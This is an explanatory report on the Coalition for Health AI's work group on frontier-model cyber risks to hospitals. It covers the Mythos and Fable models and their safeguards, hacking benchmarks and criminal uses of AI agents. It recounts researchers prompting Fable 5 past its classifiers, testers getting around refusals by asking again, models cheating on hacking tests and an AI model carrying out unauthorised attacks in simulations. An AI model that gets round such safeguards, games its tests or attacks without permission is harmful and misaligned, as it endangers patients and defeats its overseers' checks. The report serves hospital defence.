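# The Coalition for Health AI's work group on frontier AI cybersecurity risks

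## Background: the coalition, the new AI models and hospital security

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US nonprofit that publishes guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in health care. On August 12, 2026, it announced a work group of nearly 100 people from hospitals, insurers and technology companies. The group will help health organizations withstand cyberattacks that use the most capable AI models, and help them use the same models for defense. Healthcare Dive reported that the group plans to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks on defensive and offensive security by the end of 2026.

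### What CHAI is

Healthcare Dive dates CHAI's founding to 2021, while Health IT Analytics, in *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, gives March 2022 as the launch. Both may be right, since CHAI began as a small group of volunteers, according to Duke Health's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*, and such groups seldom have an exact starting date. CHAI lists its founding members as Mayo Clinic, Duke Health, Johns Hopkins, Stanford Medicine, several parts of the University of California, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

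The volunteers became a formal organization in early 2024. That March, CHAI (2024) named its first chief executive, Brian Anderson, a physician and co-founder who came from MITRE. John Halamka, another co-founder and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, became chair of the board. Later that month, CHAI (2024) announced founding partners that had committed expertise and resources to the new corporation, CHAI, Inc. The 20 partners included Kaiser Permanente, Amazon, CVS Health and Boston Children's Hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems, disruptors back AI nonprofit*. CHAI has also received charitable money, and it names the SCAN Foundation, the California Health Care Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation among its supporters.

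In 2024, CHAI's main proposal was a national network of laboratories, at places such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford, that would test AI tools before hospitals adopted them. CHAI also wrote a "model card" template, on which developers record an AI product's purpose and risks, and worked on guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. In 2026 it added playbooks on how health systems should govern their AI tools, with help from more than 150 clinicians and AI specialists. The playbooks include cybersecurity among the things a hospital needs in place before it deploys AI, but defending hospitals against attackers who use AI is a new subject for CHAI.

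CHAI's membership has grown from about 150 organizations at the time of that first blueprint to 1,300 in March 2024 and nearly 3,000 now. The latest figure seems to overstate membership, because CHAI's *Who we are* also gives it as the number of organizations represented by some 4,000 "followers". Only 218 members, roughly 7% of the total, are health systems, though a single system can run dozens of hospitals. Three quarters of the members are companies, including security vendors such as Rubrik, which joined five weeks before the August announcement, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Rubrik joins health AI coalition amid cyber resilience push*. Hospitals have more influence in the work group, where security chiefs from eight health systems sit on the 14-member leadership council. It would still be sensible for a hospital to check whether the finished playbooks recommend security practices or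 vendors' products.

CHAI is a private nonprofit, but it calls itself a public-private partnership, which can suggest more official standing than it has. Federal bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health took part in its early work as observers, and CHAI says it still collaborates with federal and state agencies. However, it cannot fine or license anybody, and a hospital can ignore its guidance without breaking the law. It also cannot count on much political backing. Healthcare Dive reported that federal officials publicly attacked the coalition in 2025, saying it would stifle health technology startups with regulation.

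Voluntary guidance is common in this field. The federal health department's list of priority security practices for hospitals is also voluntary, according to *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office.

### The security terms, with one small hospital as the example

A 40-bed hospital in a farming county might buy a remote-login program from an outside company so its doctors can read test results at home. If a developer made a mistake in that program, an oddly formed request could get past the password check. A flaw like this, in software or in how someone has set it up, is a *vulnerability*. All large programs have bugs, and a few are dangerous. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, explains that many have gone unnoticed for years because only a few experts had the skill to find them. A *zero-day* is a flaw that even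 the program's maker does not know about.

An *exploit* is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. In this example, it is the exact request that opens the hospital's login page without a password. A *patch* is a software update that removes the flaw. Suppose the maker releases a patch on a Monday. The hospital's two IT staff want to test it and then need an hour when the wards can do without the program, so they install it on Saturday.

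Those five days are dangerous because an attacker can compare the patched program with the old one, find the mistake, and use it against everyone who has not yet installed the update. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that the victim has not patched, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The *time to exploit* is the interval between a flaw becoming known and somebody using a working exploit. Much of the worry about new AI models is that this interval is now shorter than the hospital's five days.

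The most valuable thing on a hospital's network is *protected health information* (PHI), patient data that identifies a person and that US privacy law protects, such as a name next to a diagnosis. An attacker who gets in can copy this data and then run *ransomware*, malicious software that locks files and systems until the victim pays. Backups can restore the locked files, but the attacker can still threaten to publish the copies.

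When a hospital's computers are off, staff keep treating patients using *downtime procedures*, which are paper charts and other manual methods, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, reported that two health systems, AnMed in South Carolina and JPS Health in Texas, used downtime procedures and patient-diversion plans during disruptions in 2026.

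In a large health system, the *chief information security officer* (CISO) is responsible for preventing all this. The 40-bed hospital may have no CISO, in which case the IT manager does the job alongside other work.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. A model that only answers questions could explain the hospital's login flaw to an attacker. An agent could find the login page, recognize the unpatched version, write an exploit, use the error message to fix the exploit if it failed, and then move on to the file server. The IT manager could also use an agent to list every machine that runs the login program, check which ones lack the patch and prepare the updates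 for approval.

### From Mythos Preview to the work group

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of serious ones. It gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their products before attackers had anything comparable.

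These claims came from the company that developed the model, but others could check some of the results. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and its maintainers have since patched it. *Mythos-class* soon became the usual label for models with similar abilities.

Unauthorized users got past the access restrictions within a month. Reuters reported on April 22 that they had reached the model through an outside vendor's systems, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity center. Anthropic revoked their access and reported no similar incidents.

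Hospital security leaders voiced alarm in May. Jason Elrod, the CISO of MultiCare Health System, told Digital Health Insights that health care, like nearly all critical infrastructure, was not prepared for the speed and impact of what was coming (*What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?*, 2026). In the same article, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the nonprofit through which health organizations share information about cyber threats, said that "people could die" in a long outage. Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* reports that Weiss particularly feared rapid, coordinated outages at several hospitals in one region, which would leave patients with fewer places to go.

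Health-ISAC and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics published a threat bulletin on May 12. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that similar models without controls would spread online by the middle or end of 2026. Health-ISAC's precedent was Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for simulating break-ins that criminals have used against hospitals and others since it appeared in 2012. Serious progress against that abuse came only in 2023, according to TechTarget's report on the bulletin.

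Some hospital executives were calmer. Scott Dresen, the CISO of Corewell Health in Michigan, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* that such models don't create entirely new risks, but they shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, and make sophisticated attacks easier to commit. This description is probably more accurate, since the OpenBSD flaw existed for 27 years before any model found it. But having less time to respond is still a serious problem for a hospital with two IT staff, who are already short of time. Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, complained that Anthropic's list of partners appeared to include nobody from health care.

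By early June Anthropic had widened access to about 200 organizations. On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released two versions of a newer model: Claude Mythos 5 for the organizations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), advertised Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model on general release.

The two versions share one underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask of Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would sometimes stop harmless requests. An attacker targeting the imaginary hospital should get no hacking help from Fable 5, but the IT manager who wants to search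 the hospital's own systems for security holes will probably get the weaker model too.

The safeguards were in dispute within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

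Anthropic argued in its defense that the technique had exposed nothing special, because every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. That is a fair point in favor of Fable 5, but it also means anyone looking for this sort of help could already get it from commercially available models.

CHAI announced its work group six weeks after Fable 5 returned. It said that the release of Mythos and Fable had "fundamentally changed" the threat to health care, Healthcare Dive reported. But ordinary criminals could not get Mythos, and Fable came with its hacking abilities blocked. The danger to hospitals from models this strong therefore depends on somebody getting around those barriers or a rival releasing an equally strong model without them. Health-ISAC expected such a rival release within months, and Dresen was already planning for such abilities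 to become widely available.

Anderson said in Digital Health Insights' *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026) that hospital CISOs were excited by Project Glasswing and by Project Daybreak, a similar program from OpenAI, but pressed for an effort that accounted for how health care differs from other industries.

As of December 2026, Mythos Preview is several releases old. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which it still limited to vetted partners, and made Fable 5.1 generally available, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Since October 6, security professionals can apply for access to Mythos 5.1 and its successors through an expanded verification program with three levels of access.

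## Who is in the work group and what it will publish

The work group's nearly 100 members meet every two weeks, and the 14-person leadership council directs the work. An organization has to join CHAI to take part. According to CHAI, anyone can subscribe to a newsletter about the project, but only members can use the discussion forums and shared resources. A hospital outside the coalition will probably have little influence on the playbooks before they are published.

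### The leadership council

The Becker's Hospital Review article *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks* names the eight council members who work for health systems. All eight are CISOs, and Randy Arvay is also Duke Health's chief technology officer.

| Council member | Employer | Kind of organization |
|---|---|---|
| Randy Arvay | Duke Health, North Carolina | Academic medical center |
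| James Case | Baptist Health, Jacksonville, Florida | Regional hospital system |
| John Flores | University of Texas Medical Branch, Galveston | Academic medical center |
| Kevin Hamel | Hartford HealthCare, Connecticut | Regional hospital system |
| Bruce James | Boston Children's Hospital | Teaching hospital for children |
| Shawn Kelly | UCI Health, Orange, California | Academic medical center |
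| Isaiah Nathaniel | Delaware Valley Community Health, Philadelphia | Community health center |
| Janet Rathod | Johns Hopkins Health System, Baltimore | Academic medical center |

Five of the eight work at teaching institutions, which tend to have more security staff than other hospitals. A good part of the council comes from Duke, Johns Hopkins and Boston Children's, which have all backed CHAI since its early years. Nathaniel is the clearest exception, since a community health center runs local clinics and usually has a small budget. None of the eight comes from a small rural hospital like the imaginary one with 40 beds and two IT staff.

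Healthcare Dive lists only the types of employer for the other six seats: health technology companies, cybersecurity companies, organizations that share information about threats, and standards bodies. Health-ISAC would fit the third type but is not named. Whether insurers have a seat is also unclear. The NonProfit Times' *Clinicians Focus On Responsible Health AI* (2026) describes a council of "health system, payer, and industry experts" (payers are insurers and others who cover the cost of care), but Healthcare Dive's list includes no payers.

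Patients and clinicians seem to be missing from the council. CHAI counts more than 100 professional organizations and patient advocacy groups among its members, but no press account lists one of them on the council. Some may be among the work group's other members. Their absence from the council would matter most for decisions that are partly medical. If an intruder is moving through a hospital's network, disconnecting the laboratory system may protect the data best, but a doctor in intensive care could be waiting for a blood result from it. Making that decision well requires the knowledge of a doctor or nurse as well as a CISO.

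### Why CHAI started the group

CHAI says it formed the work group because frontier models are shortening attacks "from days to minutes" and "industrializing" ransomware and the theft of protected health information (PHI). The work group's page includes no measurements to support this. CHAI also expects the same models to help defenders, especially in managing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

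The council members talk mostly about catching up. Flores said that advances in AI "fundamentally change our threat level" and asked for "a real toolkit", according to PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks*. In the same article, Nathaniel said that conditions inside health systems, particularly those in poorer communities, suggested "a new playbook is needed". Arvay told Digital Health Insights that AI "has enabled the wrong side of the attack surface", apparently meaning that attackers have so far gained more from it than defenders.

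None of those statements explains why health care needs an effort of its own. Brian Anderson's explanation was demand from hospital CISOs, a "chorus of voices" he heard after Project Glasswing and Project Daybreak. Arvay listed his main worries as AI-enhanced attacks, identity security (making sure only the right people can log in) and third-party risk (the danger of break-ins through suppliers). These only partly support a separate effort for health care, because a bank's CISO could give the same list.

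The better argument for a separate effort is that outages affect hospitals differently. A bank can switch off its website for an evening and only inconvenience its customers, but a hospital without its electronic patient records has to treat people from paper charts. Hospitals therefore need their own guidance on when to disconnect a system and how to keep working without it. They have less need for their own guidance on finding flaws in a web server, because a bank may run the same one. The playbooks will probably contribute most on outages, patient data and medical equipment.

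Anderson also said that some members from major health systems and cybersecurity companies may get early access to frontier models, and that others could draw on what they learned in Glasswing and Daybreak. This would be a gain for health care after complaints in the spring that it had no place among Anthropic's partners. But saying that members may get access falls well short of an agreement with an AI company. What people from Glasswing can share also depends on what Anthropic lets them disclose. Anthropic required nondisclosure agreements at first and later loosened its rules, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

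Early access could also make the guidance harder for small hospitals to use. If Duke's team tests its own network with a restricted model and writes down the steps that worked, an IT manager at a small hospital may not be able to repeat them because of the safeguards on generally available models. For each procedure, the playbooks would have to state which model the team used and what a hospital can do without it.

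### The promised documents

CHAI has called its planned documents the sector's first practical, peer-developed guidance on these risks. None appeared to have been published by December 6, a little over three weeks before the group's end-of-year deadline. Their contents are therefore known only from short descriptions, which differ slightly. Becker's Hospital Review and Healthcare Dive both list a defensive playbook, an offensive playbook and a risk assessment tool. Four weeks later, Digital Health Insights reported plans for an "operational" playbook, a defensive one, and "policy briefs and playbooks" to help CISOs identify and reduce risk.

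| Product | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive playbook | Security leaders in health care | Deciding where to concentrate against attackers who use frontier models |
| Offensive or operational playbook | CISOs of health systems and insurers | Adding AI tools to an organization's own security work |
| Frontier AI cyber risk assessment tool | Probably health systems, insurers and health technology companies, CHAI's audience for the project as a whole | Assessing an organization's exposure |
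| Policy briefs | Apparently CISOs, though such briefs more often address lawmakers and officials | Unclear from the published descriptions |

In computer security, "offensive" normally refers to authorized attacks on one's own systems, as when a hospital hires testers to break in and report how they did it. A hospital board could mistake it for hacking back at criminals, but US law generally forbids private organizations from breaking into someone else's computers, even an attacker's.

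The offensive and operational playbooks are probably the same document under two names. Digital Health Insights introduces the operational playbook, then reports that Arvay's team will help with the technical parts of the "offensive and defensive playbooks". The word "operational" comes from CHAI, whose page for the work group refers to "defensive and operational practices". The NonProfit Times, restating CHAI's announcement, gives the group two aims, defending against attacks and "harnessing frontier models for defense", which fits two playbooks rather than three.

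The work group could still publish two documents, since an operational playbook would ordinarily cover much that isn't considered offensive, such as using a model to sort through thousands of security alerts. If there is only one, its scope is uncertain. It might cover testing one's own systems, which would mainly serve organizations with specialists who can run such tests safely, or everyday security work with AI, which would be useful to far more hospitals, including those with two IT staff.

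Digital Health Insights does not mention the risk assessment tool by name, but its "playbooks to help CISOs identify and mitigate risk" may well be the same thing. However, an assessment tool might be a questionnaire that an IT manager fills in over an afternoon, while a playbook might be a long document to read and apply.

Anderson said that if the documents reached only experts at leading academic centers and wealthy urban hospitals, "this would be a failure". Arvay added that the group wants to offer a series of practical steps with technical depth, and does not want to recommend huge spending. In September, a month after announcing its council, the group was still working to engage CISOs at rural hospitals and regional community health centers. Part of the difficulty is that many small hospitals have no CISO. The group might do better to recruit a few IT managers who do that job alongside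 their other duties, and ask them to try out the drafts.

### How CHAI writes a playbook

The best guide to how the work group will operate is the set of playbooks on AI governance that CHAI released in May 2026. The 150 or more contributors came from over 100 health care organizations and took part through work groups, workshops and several calls for feedback, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on medical equipment. The playbooks cover eight areas:

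- AI policy
- organizational structures
- organizational resources
- management of an AI tool over its whole life
- risk and impact assessments
- data management
- management of outside suppliers
- education, training and feedback

In each area, CHAI sets baseline controls, which are practices every organization should have in place, and provides examples and tools for implementing them. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* reported that CHAI wants each organization to interpret the controls in its own context. They also give hospitals a framework for earning a voluntary AI certification from the Joint Commission.

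For example, a control might require someone to approve every AI tool before staff use it. A large health system could meet that requirement by setting up a committee with a lawyer, a statistician and several doctors, while a 40-bed hospital could give the job to its IT manager and one physician. Chandra Beasley, the IT director of an association of community health centers in South Carolina, praised the playbooks for recognizing how little capacity such centers have. Her comment appeared in CHAI's own press release, so it shows goodwill but is not yet evidence that small centers can use the playbooks.

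This method should work well for the parts of cybersecurity that require people to assign responsibilities and agree on rules. A hospital has to decide in advance who may disconnect a system during an attack, whom to call at night, and how quickly a software supplier must report a flaw. People from 100 organizations will know many ways these arrangements fail.

Flexible controls work less well where a hospital needs a specific time limit. If a control requires staff to install urgent patches "promptly", a hospital with two IT staff could decide that five days is prompt. It would then be following the playbook, but an attacker would have the same five days as before. CHAI would have to set time limits and specify what a hospital should do when it cannot meet them, such as disconnecting the unpatched program from the internet.

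Workshops are also a poor way to settle technical facts. Anderson's example of a defensive measure was an AI agent that responds to break-ins within milliseconds, with little or no human involvement. Experienced CISOs at a workshop could agree that this sounds promising and still not know how often the agent would lock out a nurse by mistake. To find out, someone would have to run it on a copy of a hospital network for some weeks and count the errors.

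Time is the biggest constraint. The group had 20 weeks, or about ten meetings, between the announcement and the end of the year to produce at least three products. The governance playbooks came out eleven months after CHAI and the Joint Commission announced their partnership, and eight months after the two published a first, more general guidance document. A one-month period for outside comments would take about a fifth of the cybersecurity group's time. Members do work between meetings, for example through Arvay's staff at Duke, but the several rounds of feedback that the governance playbooks went through would be hard to fit into this schedule.

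CHAI's list of announcements shows four new guides between July 15 and August 5, 2026, on subjects from AI agents to matching patients with clinical trials. CHAI can therefore publish quickly when it has material ready, but it may have spent many months on each guide.

The subject has also changed while the group has been writing. In October, for example, Anthropic opened its expanded verification program for security professionals, so any advice drafted in September on how a hospital can get access to a restricted model would have needed rewriting a few weeks later. A short, dated first edition in December, with a promise of regular updates, would probably serve hospitals better than a complete manual. Advice about particular models would need frequent revision, though advice on authority and downtime could stay the same for years.

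### Security companies among the members

Cybersecurity companies have people on the council and in the wider work group. These companies see attacks on hundreds of customers, so they may notice a new method weeks before a hospital's security team, which mostly sees attacks on its own network. Some may also get the early access to frontier models that Anderson described. But they sell the kinds of protection that the playbooks are likely to recommend.

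Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery systems, joined CHAI to work with other members on cyber resilience and AI governance, Tarre reported. In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview on the coalition's website, Rubrik's health care technology chief, Joshua Howell, argued that security has traditionally emphasized prevention, and that organizations must also be able to restore operations when something goes wrong. Rubrik also advertises a product that uses Anthropic's Mythos to run simulated attacks on a secure copy of a customer's code. Press accounts of the work group do not mention Rubrik, and the company may not be involved, but a company with such products would have an obvious interest in both playbooks.

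Despite that interest, advice to keep backups that an intruder cannot reach and to practice restoring from them belongs in any sensible playbook for hospitals. The risk lies in how the group words the recommendation. The 40-bed hospital could follow "Keep one copy of patient records offline and test it every three months" with equipment it already owns, but to follow "Deploy an AI-driven recovery platform" it would have to buy from one of a handful of sellers.

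Anderson told Digital Health Insights that he imagined a future in which the security products offered to CISOs "are going to be based off of these best practices". Hospitals could then buy a product knowing that it matched the guidance. Companies in the work group would learn early what hospitals will soon want to buy and have some influence over it, so the wording of the guidance could be worth a lot of money to them.

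CHAI does not appear to have answered this concern directly, though Arvay has said the group does not aim to recommend huge spending. During the federal attacks of 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, made a different charge, calling CHAI a potential "cartel". Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and did not replace regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. That is a reasonable reply to someone who mistakes CHAI for a regulator, but it is less useful to an IT manager who chooses to follow the playbook and wants to know who wrote the chapter on backups.

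The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), which the government recognizes as the industry's council, has a cybersecurity working group that publishes free guidance and limits the role of security companies. They can join only as advisors without a vote, and advisors may make up no more than 15% of the group's private-sector membership, according to its *Cybersecurity Working Group Organizational Members*. Advisors are currently 51 of 483 members, or about 11%. The rule does not remove all commercial interests, since drug companies such as AbbVie can vote. CHAI could get some of the same benefit late in the process by naming each chapter's contributors and their employers, and by describing what a protection must do without requiring a particular type of product.

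## How frontier models change a cyberattack

The right advice for a hospital depends on which parts of an attack a frontier model speeds up. A ransomware gang has to find a way into the network, turn a flaw into a working exploit, move from the first machine to the important ones, copy the patient data and lock the systems. Testers have measured fairly well how models perform at writing exploits and moving through a network. They have published much less about how models help attackers get in, or what models add once attackers control the network.

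### Finding a way in

An attacker who gets a nurse to type a password into a fake login page doesn't need a software flaw. A model can write the email that sends the nurse to that page, and a different email for every other employee. But criminals were tricking hospital staff long before they had AI, and the main cybersecurity tests don't measure how much a model helps them do it.

When an attacker does need a flaw, a model can read far more code than a person can. The best-known flaw found this way is the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April, the month Mythos Preview was announced, and 262% above it in May.

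Funding may explain part of that increase. Project Glasswing gave its partners up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, so they were also searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found the OpenBSD flaw too. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools.

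Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this stage probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This saves both attackers and defenders a lot of checking.

Hospitals also use a lot of commercial software whose makers keep the source code secret. An attacker who has only the finished program must take it apart to work out how it functions, which used to require a specialist. OpenAI (2026) tested its autumn model, GPT-6 Astra, on 262 of these reverse-engineering tasks, drawn from 19 private programs that the model could not have seen in training. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Secret source code therefore protects a hospital's software less than it did a year ago. Anthropic lets the public version of its autumn model, Fable 5.1, look for flaws in source code but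 not in finished programs, because attackers are more likely to want help with the latter.

A model can't change how much a hospital exposes to the internet. If the imaginary 40-bed hospital exposes only its remote-login page, and the IT manager has installed every patch, an attacker still needs a zero-day in the login software or someone to trick.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The improvement is clearest at this stage. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, argues that recent models follow the long-term trend rather than making a sudden jump. It cites scores on a software engineering test, which researchers had forecast quite accurately a year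 ahead. Epoch's index is better evidence because it measures hacking directly. But the disagreement matters little to a hospital in practice, since the old trend was steep too.

Cybench, one of the tests in the index, has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, the model must break into a specially prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solves essentially all of them, so Cybench can no longer show which of the strongest models is better, and testers have moved on to real software.

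For example, Anthropic gave its newer model, Mythos 5.1, a set of 50 types of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Mythos 5, released in June, succeeded in 221. The task was easier than a real attack because an earlier model had already found the crashes and Anthropic had removed the "sandbox", the barrier that stops an attacker who takes over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

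In a harder test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with standard research tools, and told it to find new flaws and exploit them. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

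These times are short compared with the five days the imaginary hospital takes to install a patch. Astra also had to find the flaws first, while an attacker who starts with a published patch already knows roughly where to look.

The experiments also suggest that an attacker needs less skill. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely overnight, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no count of failed attempts. The engineers also worked at an AI company and had a model that criminals couldn't get. Still, it is consistent with OpenAI's result, since the experts in that experiment didn't contribute their expertise.

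Some of the benchmark scores are probably too high. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw in the same software from memory. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The long experiments with new flaws are more convincing because a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody has published.

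### Moving through the network

To get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records, an intruder has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords and take over one machine after another. AISI built a simulated company network to measure this. The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four separate parts of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

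Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the first simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In the spring, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Hospitals have comparable equipment in their heating, ventilation and power systems.

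Models perform better with more computing power. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget would probably get somewhat better results than the published scores.

But the simulated network has no security team or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The model also starts inside the network, so the tests don't measure whether it can break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A hospital with two IT staff and nobody watching the alerts overnight is closer to the simulation than Duke or Johns Hopkins would be.

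AISI's list of publications up to October 26 includes no results on these simulations for the models of autumn 2026. Its September post on Astra covered a separate problem, attacks that the model carried out in simulations without permission. The best substitute is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no flaws planted in advance. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor solved 34.

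| Difficulty of the challenge | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In a separate set of multi-stage attacks, which require a model to plan and recover from its own mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from its predecessor's 27%. Its score for evading detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. If that holds in real networks, the newest models are getting much better at carrying out attacks but hardly any better at staying unnoticed. The lack of progress on evasion would help only hospitals that monitor their networks.

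Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have every available protection in place. But OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", which requires a model to exploit many hardened systems or carry out new kinds of attack on them without human help. The two companies used different tests, and OpenAI gave Astra source code and up to 64 assistant agents. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in a category for models that still need people to complete large operations, but warned that it was getting closer to the next category.

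### Copying the data and locking the systems

Published tests provide little evidence about these last stages, but some of the limits are physical. If the hospital's internet connection can send 100 megabits a second, an attacker would need about 22 hours to copy out one terabyte of scans and files, whatever software they used. If the patients' names, diagnoses and insurance numbers came to five gigabytes, the attacker could copy them in about seven minutes. A model can save the attacker time by picking out the valuable files, which used to require a person to read through folders.

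Locking the hospital's systems is probably the stage of an attack that frontier models change least. Ordinary ransomware already does this automatically, and its speed depends on the hospital's disks and network. A model might help an attacker decide what to lock first, but people still have to negotiate the ransom and launder the money.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes the clearest criminal case involving health care. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The agent searched for targets, collected passwords, broke into networks and helped choose which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but didn't lock any files.

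The same report described someone who had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This person apparently could not have written working malware without AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not list hospitals among the types of target.

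These cases count as confirmed because Anthropic could see what the attackers had typed, although Anthropic is also the only source for them. No equally well-documented attack on a health organization seems to have become public in 2026, and for this year there is mostly suspicion. Becker's Hospital Review reported CHAI's statement that the models Anthropic released in June had sped up cyberattacks and the theft of patient data. That claim is about attacks that have already happened, so it needs actual incidents to support it. The model on general release is also unlikely to have caused this, since Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, performed almost identically to the older Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

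Confirming that an attacker used an AI agent will probably get harder. A hospital that investigates a break-in can see which machines the intruder touched, but it usually can't tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands. AI companies can sometimes tell from their own records, but no company has those records if the intruder runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

### When criminals could have a Mythos-class model

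In their May bulletin, Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics expected uncontrolled models of this kind to spread by the middle or end of 2026, and compared the danger to criminals' abuse of Cobalt Strike.

The comparison with Cobalt Strike is apt because both products were made for useful work and both help less skilled attackers, but it may be too optimistic. Cobalt Strike's owner has an interest in stopping illegal copies, and investigators can find and shut down the control servers that criminals need to use it. An *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, runs wherever its user likes, and its developer can't recall it.

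Safeguards on these models are weak as well. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

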